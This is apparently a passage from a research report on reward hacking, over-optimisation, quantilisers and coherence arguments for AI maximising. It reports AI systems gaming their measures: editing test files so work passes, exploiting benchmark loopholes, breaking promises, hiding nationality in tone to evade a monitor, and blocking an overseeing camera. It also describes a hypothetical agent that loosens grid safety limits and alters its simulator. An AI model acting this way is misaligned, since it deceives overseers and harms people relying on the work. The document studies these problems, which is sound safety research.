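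There is some evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tools and counts how often they exploit a loophole. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9 per cent of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares this with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had much less reinforcement learning, but treats the comparison as only suggestive because both models are from the same family. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the benchmark's tasks and had an exploit rate of zero, while GPT-4o completed 79.5 per cent and exploited loopholes in 0.9 per cent of cases.

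*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that on five agent benchmarks, confirmed violations generally became more common with successive model releases, though not at every step. The rates also depend on how many loopholes a benchmark contains, so the paper presents them as a description of the trend, not a measure of the models' character.

### A goal or a collection of habits

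A model that cheats may have learned a few tricks, such as skipping tests that fail, or it may work out what the grader rewards and do that. We can't tell which by counting its exploits. After engineers close a loophole, a model that had learned only that trick can no longer cheat, but one that aims for whatever the grader rewards looks for another way.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate these possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, did this in three steps:

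1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and staff memos, that described what the grader rewards. In one set the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In another set the preferences were the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences.
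3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their code.

If G is the grader, D is the rival authority and R is how often the code has a certain feature, the measure is

R(when G wants the feature and D doesn't) − R(when D wants it and G doesn't)

The rival is included because a model whose only goal is to please its users might also copy the grader's taste, on the assumption that users share it. When what users want conflicts with the grader's taste, that goal no longer explains why a model would copy the grader.

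Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots taken during the reinforcement learning of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

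| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A further test used models from Redwood Research, which had trained them until they learned to pass programming tasks by changing the test files. This training raised one model's tendency to follow the grader on a point of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points, but a second model's only from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention test files, so the first model had evidently learned something broader than how to change them.

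These results are hard to explain with fixed habits alone. In expected-utility terms, the documents change the model's predictions about what the grader will approve of, and its actions change as they would if its utility function included approval. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the network's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So at least some trained networks do have something like a score to use when they run, although it is a belief about a grader and may be wrong.

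But this doesn't show that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense. The honesty test comes closest, because the late snapshot usually gave up the task when it believed the grader wanted honesty. However, both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, and both made the early snapshot break promises much less often, so part of the effect may come from the subject matter. None of the tests offered the model control over its own reward, so they don't show whether it would take that control. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to get something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

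Other results suggest that models learn habits rather than a single consistent goal. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes, and found that how often a model cheated in one setting didn't predict how often it cheated in another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some loopholes were harder to find, and a model with such a goal would miss those too. Højmark and colleagues themselves describe reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation. Most of their tests are short programming tasks, and the trend over time comes from a single training run.

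Heavy reinforcement learning can probably give a language model a fairly general tendency to do what it predicts a grader will favour, at least in settings that resemble its training. Turner was right that this does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. But his robot example was a poor guide to a model that already has a concept of a grader before this training begins.

This tendency makes safety tests harder to interpret. If the late snapshot believes the grader rewards honesty, it would look honest and pass the test. Training it further against dishonesty might only improve its beliefs about what graders check. METR has a related concern that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to hide its faults.

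### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Developers can also change what the reward depends on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it, so an early step that makes later cheating possible becomes more likely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this credit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and the training program scores each step by

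r(MONA) = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the results, of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. A model grades the tests for correctness only. In this invented example, easy tests and thorough tests both score 0.9, but the agent's code then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so it pushes the agent towards easy tests. MONA scores the test-writing step separately, so that step gets 0.9 either way and training doesn't push the agent towards easy tests.

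Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, prompted to program badly so that it had room to improve. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote easy tests and earned a high measured reward, but its programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

In their second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully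 for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and hid it in the tone instead. The researchers suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, which would mean its proposal distribution mattered more here than the reward did.

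The third experiment used a simulated grid in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the episode when it records a box going in. An agent that looks far enough ahead pushes one box in front of the camera to block its view, then collects the reward for both boxes. The researchers varied the horizon, which is how many steps of future reward counted in training. A fully short-sighted agent with good approval scores pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

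These are small experiments, two of them only two steps long, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. The method doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that just returns the expected answers, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step. The approval must also be independent of results. When the researchers based it on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the discrimination came back.

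The agent performs less well because it doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have given it a low score. Discouraging such a move would have brought no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. The lower performance is easier to justify where the measure of success is faulty and an agent could do serious harm by exploiting it.

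Developers can choose a middle course by counting the real reward from the next M steps and relying on the overseer's judgement beyond that. A larger M makes the agent stronger but gives it more room to cheat. Developers can also give the overseer better information, for example by simulating what would follow from each step. The closer the approval comes to the actual result, the more strategies the agent can learn. If the overseer waits for the final outcome before approving anything, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

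## Taking the highest score: what strong selection does to errors

The idealised agent takes the action with the highest score, which is the best available action if every score is right. But if the scores contain errors, choosing this way favours actions whose scores are too high as well as actions that are good.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, an analyst estimates the values of three options, all worth exactly zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the analyst picks the highest of the three, which averages 0.85. The chosen option is therefore worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

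The average disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, to 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error that had made the curse look much milder.

Now suppose the true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that some choices are better than others.

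| Number of options | Winner's expected estimate | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the winner's estimate is error in every row. An estimate of 4 might combine a true value of 3 with an error of 1, or a true value of 1 with an error of 3. Both are equally likely here, because true values and errors have the same distribution. More generally, if both are normal and independent, the real share of a score above the average is

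variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the true values, only a fifth of the winner's lead over the average would be real. Even then, choosing from more options would exaggerate the winner's score further but also raise its true value.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before comparing them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the example, halving every estimate removes the expected disappointment without changing the winner. When some estimates are less reliable than others, they shrink more, which can change the winner. An estimate of 5 whose error has a variance of 4 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 4 whose error has a variance of 1 shrinks to 2.

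An idealised agent with correct probabilities has already made this adjustment, because expected utility is an average over everything the agent is unsure of. On average, its choices turn out as well as it expects, measured by its own utility function. For safety, the important error is the gap between that function and what people want. The coding agent from the start of the report correctly predicted that the edited tests would probably pass, but the engineers were worse off.

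### Errors that are occasionally huge

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Suppose instead that 99 errors in 100 are as before, but the remaining one comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. A grader that sometimes gives absurd marks would produce errors like these.

With 10 options, the winner's true value averages 1.04, almost as good as before. With 100 options it averages 1.09, compared with 1.77 before. With 1,000 options it averages about 0.03, hardly better than an option picked at random. About ten of the 1,000 options have one of the wild errors, about half of those errors are positive, and the option with the largest positive error nearly always wins.

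Mathematicians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The example isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it behaves as if it were over this range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about accepting only options that score above a threshold, as that threshold keeps rising. If the errors are independent of the true values and have light enough tails, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, that average falls back to the average true value of all the options. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

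### How far selection moves a model

Developers usually select by starting from a base model and shifting its probabilities. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σₐ π(a) × ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

where π₀(a) is the base model's probability for answer a and π(a) is the new probability. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a system always gives one answer to which the base model gave a probability of one in 1,000, it is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

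For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking the base model's answers from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. An answer at rank u wins only if the other n − 1 candidates rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, this is 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9.

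The gains from sampling therefore diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K can raise the average true value by at most σ√(2K). For 1,000 candidates this limit is 3.44σ, slightly above the 3.24σ that perfect scores would achieve. Doubling the limit takes four times the divergence, which requires about 50 billion candidates.

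In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often subtract a penalty of β × KL from the reward, where KL is the model's divergence from the base model, hoping to keep the model where the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose a policy behaves like the base model except that, with probability 10/t, it gives an answer whose score is too high by t. This adds about 10 to the average reward. The penalty depends on how rare such answers were in the base model.

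| Size of the error (t) | How often the policy exploits it | KL if the base probability is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | KL if the base probability is 1/t² (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.00015 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy gets its extra reward with almost no penalty, while its answers are practically no better than the base model's. Training may not find such a policy, and none exists if the reward has an upper limit. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, so they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training works as well as it does.

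### Over-optimisation in experiments

Over-optimisation means selecting so hard for a measured score that the true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices. They then selected answers with a small model and checked them with the large one.

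The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the small model's scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is not the penalty strength above. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

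Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the true value would keep rising if the errors were of that kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the small model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the model would keep scoring them higher long after the extra length had stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but didn't over-optimise more. All these results measure how well one model imitates another, so they don't cover any gap between the large model and real people. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for systems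 that can deliberately manipulate their reward model.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study selection when the model runs. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. The theorem allows a steady rise, a steady fall, or a fall followed by a rise, although they describe a rise followed by a fall as inevitable. Their method for finding the best n needs examples with known true rewards, which are hardest to get for tasks that people can't judge well.

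*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as the number of candidate answers grows. Its correction method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers the score of any answer that looks unlike the typical ones. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as candidates were added.

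The 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues measured how much selection a given amount of human feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of known answers that are relevant to a new question, their limit on the real gain is

σ√( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Beyond a certain point, increasing K doesn't help unless the developer also collects more comparisons. The benefit from comparisons grows slowly too. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

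They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges, and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 questions. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, but a curve based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data strongly support diminishing returns but only weakly support this formula.

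### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that limits its own selection. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would handle the task like this:

1. Start with a base distribution of plans, such as those that human traders would make.
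2. Rank the plans by how much money the agent expects them to win.
3. Keep the highest-ranked plans that together have a fraction q of the base distribution's probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

The last step multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by 1/q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so for any cost that is never negative,

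expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The agent doesn't need to know what the cost is. Taylor also proved that, if we know only that the average cost under the base distribution is below some limit, no other method can win more without risking a higher expected cost.

Suppose one human plan in 10,000 would cause a crash costing 1,000,000, so the expected cost of copying people is 100. Suppose also that expected winnings are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

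| Fraction kept (q) | Average score of the chosen plan | Highest possible chance of a crash | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies people) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |

Each tightening of the selection brings a smaller gain than the last, but multiplies the greatest possible harm by ten. If the plan that causes a crash also makes the most money, a maximiser would always choose it.

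Simon's satisficer, which accepts any plan above some threshold, has no such limit. It might decide to build a maximiser and let that do the trading, since the result would be good enough. A quantiliser would do this at most 1/q times as often as the people whose actions it samples from.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. Multiplying the risk by ten may be acceptable if it starts out tiny, but may not be if the base is a careless trader's behaviour. If the base consisted of random computer programs, short harmful programs might not be rare. The factor also compounds over repeated choices, so an agent that quantilises ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Choosing once among complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at ten, but the agent then can't use what it learns along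 the way to make better choices.

A quantiliser also gives up plans that no human trader would think of, and those plans may be the reason for wanting an AI. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilisation beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantiliser by sampling from a generative model under suitable conditions, but expresses doubt about how much safety this would add. In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantiliser an open problem.

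### Selection strength as a scale

Best-of-n sampling is close to a quantiliser because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. Training with a KL penalty has a similar limit if the reward is bounded. In the earlier example, with a penalty strength of 0.1, that limit was a factor of e¹⁰. These limits allow a rough comparison of methods.

| Method | Most it can multiply an answer's probability |
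|---|---|
| Copying the base model | 1 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.1 | 10 |
| Best-of-100 sampling | 100 |
| Training with a penalty of 0.1 and rewards from 0 to 1 | about 22,000 |
| Idealised agent | no limit |

The factors multiply when developers combine methods, so best-of-100 sampling from the trained model could make an answer 2.2 million times as likely. The table gives worst cases, and a system may stay far below its limit. The KL divergence doesn't rank methods reliably either, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

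The idealised agent is at one end of this scale and pure imitation is at the other. How strongly a built system selects, relative to how accurate its scores are, is the quantity that matters, and asking whether the system "is a maximiser" hides it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine an extreme case in which a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A random or idle agent would do little damage, because causing a disaster takes skill. Their paper *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this kind of disaster as undoing benefits that earlier human activity produced.

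In their simplest model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and an agent takes the highest-scoring outcome that it can bring about. For this outcome to be safe with probability v, the objective must contain at least

(1/p) × [ v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s)) ]

bits of information about what people want. Here s is the fraction of outcomes that are safe, and p is the fraction that the agent can bring about. If s is one in 1,000, p is one in a million and v is 50 per cent, the objective needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so even 300,000 comparisons would fall far short.

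These fractions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. People's preferences are much more regular than that, so the theorem supports a warning about extreme selection better than it supports any particular number. The same paper also proves a result called Goldilocks' Law, that under mild conditions some limited amount of selection does better than none, however little information the objective contains. But the proof doesn't show how much selection is best.

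Critics of the idealised agent can fairly say that engineers routinely limit selection by penalising divergence from a base model, stopping training early and checking results on separate tests. Khalaf and colleagues write that almost all current alignment methods are designed to raise a reward while keeping the model close to the original.

Defenders reply that the limits are choices, and that competition and cheaper computing push developers to relax them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, so a company that applies stronger selection may get a better product. DAPO, a method for training reasoning models that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, already drops one limit, the KL penalty, because such models have to move far from their starting point. Cheaper computing matters more for training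 than for sampling. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n sampling it grows only with the logarithm of n.

Competition doesn't always favour more selection, because a company has a commercial reason to stop when its model visibly gets worse. This incentive works for a coding assistant whose programs crash, but much less well when the harm appears years later or falls on people who aren't customers. In those cases, the measured score and sales can both keep rising after the true value has started to fall.

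## Whether competence pushes a system towards maximising

Defenders of the idealised agent argue that a sufficiently competent system, however it is built, will act as if it maximised expected utility, because any other way of choosing wastes things the system wants. Philosophers call this a coherence argument. If it works, it answers the engineering objection, since nobody has to find a utility function inside a network, and it doesn't matter that the network never compares every action.

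### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. They proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
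- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble on Y, when both gambles have the same chance of giving Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

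The axioms make it possible to measure utilities. We can give the best outcome, say a car, a utility of 1 and the worst, getting nothing, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a bicycle and a 30 per cent chance of the car, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. A coin toss between the car and the bicycle has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the agent likes it as much as a 65 per cent chance of the car.

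The theorem gives no reason to think that a machine would satisfy the axioms. Defenders support that claim with stories in which an agent that breaks the axioms loses money.

### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky's 2017 *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the best-known version of this argument. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No set of scores fits these preferences, because onion would have to score higher than itself. If a seller charges one cent for each swap, this person could pay three cents and end up with the pizza they started with.

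| Offer the person accepts | Slice in hand | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Mushroom | 0 cents |
| Pineapple for mushroom | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Onion for pineapple | Onion | 2 cents |
| Mushroom for onion | Mushroom | 3 cents |

The person has the same kind of slice as before and three cents less. Economists call this a money pump, and the seller can repeat it until the money runs out. The person has followed a dominated strategy, one where another available strategy (here, refusing every swap) is better in some respect the person cares about and worse in none. The loss can happen without a swindler, because, as Yudkowsky points out, the fee can stand for the time someone wastes moving slices around.

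A money pump for the independence axiom uses a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais found in people's choices. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of 5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of 5 million to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, 1 million a utility of 1, and 5 million a utility of x. The first preference requires 1 > 0.9x. The second requires 0.45x > 0.5, which is the same as 0.9x > 1, so no value of x satisfies both.

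Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss that exploits this. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whichever prize a switch is set to, either the certain million or the 90 per cent chance of 5 million. Before the toss, these settings amount to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million and a 45 per cent chance of 5 million. The person prefers the second, so they pay a cent to move the switch to it. If the coin lands tails, they now prefer the certain million and pay another cent to move the switch back.

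Yudkowsky also shows how consistent values can arise without anyone thinking about them. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs 1 million dollars and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs 100,000 dollars and saves three. If he funds the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he saves one person when the same money could have saved 30. To avoid mistakes like this, he must behave roughly as if he had a fixed price for a life, accepting cheaper ways of saving one and rejecting more expensive ones, though he may find the idea of such a price repellent and never work it out.

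Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't expect to catch a very capable AI wasting resources by going in circles, because strong optimisation removes waste that is easy to detect, and people can detect only that kind. He doesn't predict that advanced AI will be perfectly coherent. He accepts that considering every possibility usually takes too much computation, and that his examples fall short of proofs.

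That allows for shortcuts, but it answers only part of the engineering objection. Money pumps exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences among the options in front of it, not its failure to think of a better option. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can therefore still lose a great deal if it doesn't generate good options.

### What counts as an outcome

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that we can't predict behaviour from the theorem alone, because even a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else.

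Shah also tested the argument by considering a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything exactly. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous there too. But the axioms about gambles don't apply in such a world, so the only remaining requirement is that the AI ranks outcomes consistently. Shah thought it absurd that a consistent ranking alone could imply a catastrophe. He didn't conclude that AI was safe, and he thought people would probably build systems with goals. But he argued that anyone who claims AI is dangerous has to explain why it would have goals of a worrying kind, and that the theorem can't provide this explanation.

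*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, describes an agent that pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another 50 to go on to Berkeley, and another 50 to return to San Francisco. The agent looks as if it has fallen for the money pump, but it may have wanted a round trip. If an outcome is a complete history of the world, no sequence of choices is incoherent, because the agent may have preferred exactly that history.

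One could instead define an outcome as the state of the world at a single moment. Ngo found that this excludes sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in the last year needn't contain any record of whether this happened. The definition also fails to catch the traveller, who returns to San Francisco older, with new memories and perhaps sunburnt, and so isn't in quite the same state as at the start. People treat such differences as unimportant, but no axiom requires a machine to do the same.

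Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later said he was no longer confident in his two definitions of an outcome, but he stood by the broad argument.

His argument still allows testable claims. An observer can choose some goods, such as money and energy, and check whether an AI wastes them. This tests whether the AI uses those goods efficiently, but it tests coherence only if the AI wants them.

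Defenders often reply that random twitching and pointless round trips are fanciful, because reinforcement learning usually rewards results and so would eliminate agents that behaved this way. This is a reasonable prediction, but it adds a premise about training to the argument. The agent would care about later outcomes because of how people trained it, not because incoherent agents lose money.

### Agents that decline to compare

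The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He found that none of the results defenders cite show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

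Thornley focused on completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still be unable to choose, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps.

Thornley proposes that an agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid money pumps by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, a person who starts with the egg and a dollar could swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet the person loses the dollar. The policy rules out the second swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar, which the person has already given up. Keeping the album is no sacrifice, because the person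 doesn't prefer the egg to it. Thornley shows that an agent that knows which trades are coming and reasons backwards from the end can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences.

The same sort of memory helps with Allais's gambles. Someone who decides before the coin toss to play for the 5 million, and sticks to that decision, pays one cent instead of two. But they may have to act against a preference after the coin lands, whereas Thornley's agent never does.

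The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who had defended money pumps in a 2022 book, objected in the comments that the agent has no reason to take the egg and the dollar into account at the second swap, because they are no longer on offer. Thornley replied that this might matter to a theory of rationality, but he was discussing what advanced machines would do. A machine could follow the policy whether or not philosophers approved of its reasons. He added that most people let the past influence their choices.

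Shah offered a small theorem of his own in the same discussion. If an agent has a fixed price for every swap between two situations, and no series of swaps can money-pump it, then its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted the proof. But having non-circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility, and an agent with a price for every swap already has something close to complete preferences.

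Another commenter noticed that Thornley's agent becomes more like a maximiser as it makes choices. Once it has chosen the album over the egg and the dollar together, it behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg. Thornley agreed, but thought the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had turned down a very wide range of options, which might never happen. The policy also requires memory, so a language model that starts each conversation afresh couldn't follow it across conversations. It could swap the egg and the dollar for the album in one conversation, then swap the album for the egg alone in the next, losing the dollar.

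Thornley's argument shows that an agent can avoid a sure loss without maximising, but not that developers will build such agents. Critics asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with preferential gaps, and Thornley said he was working on one.

### From exploitation to maximising

In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Adam Bales examined the full argument that competence leads to maximising. The first premise is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second is that sophisticated systems are unlikely to be open to such losses, because the losses would interfere with acting competently. Bales concluded that the argument is too weak to show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. He recommended using several models of advanced AI, and thought that at least sometimes a formal model matters less than working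 out which goals, if any, a system is likely to develop.

The claim that a competent agent will avoid every possible money pump is especially doubtful. A weakness harms an agent only if someone makes it the wrong series of offers, and one commenter under Thornley's post asked who would ever make such offers to a superintelligence. To remove the weakness, the agent has to give up or change some of its preferences and spend time working out a consistent ranking of everything. A system with limited time might do better to tolerate a few inconsistencies that nobody is likely to exploit.

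Yudkowsky's point about wasted time partly answers this. An agent that keeps dismantling and rebuilding the same machine loses time and materials even with no one to exploit it. That is a reason to expect competent systems to avoid repeating wasteful cycles like this often, but not a reason to expect them to lose inconsistencies that rarely matter.

### Caring about how things are done

Even if an AI did maximise expected utility, many safety arguments rely on the further assumption that its utility depends only on the state of the world, which would make it indifferent to the methods it uses. A critic pointed out in 2026 that the theorem does not require this, and described a financial trading agent whose utility depends on its actions.

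The design starts from an ordinary agent that maximises profit. The new agent gets a utility of 1 for doing what the profit-maximiser would do if that is legal, 1 for making no trade if it is not, and 0 for anything else. These preferences satisfy all four axioms. If the profit-maximiser would break the law on one day in 20, the new agent makes no trade that day and earns the same profits on the other 19.

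An agent's goals may also be narrow. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any person, and opponents can't exploit its play within the game, but it doesn't try to interfere with their computers.

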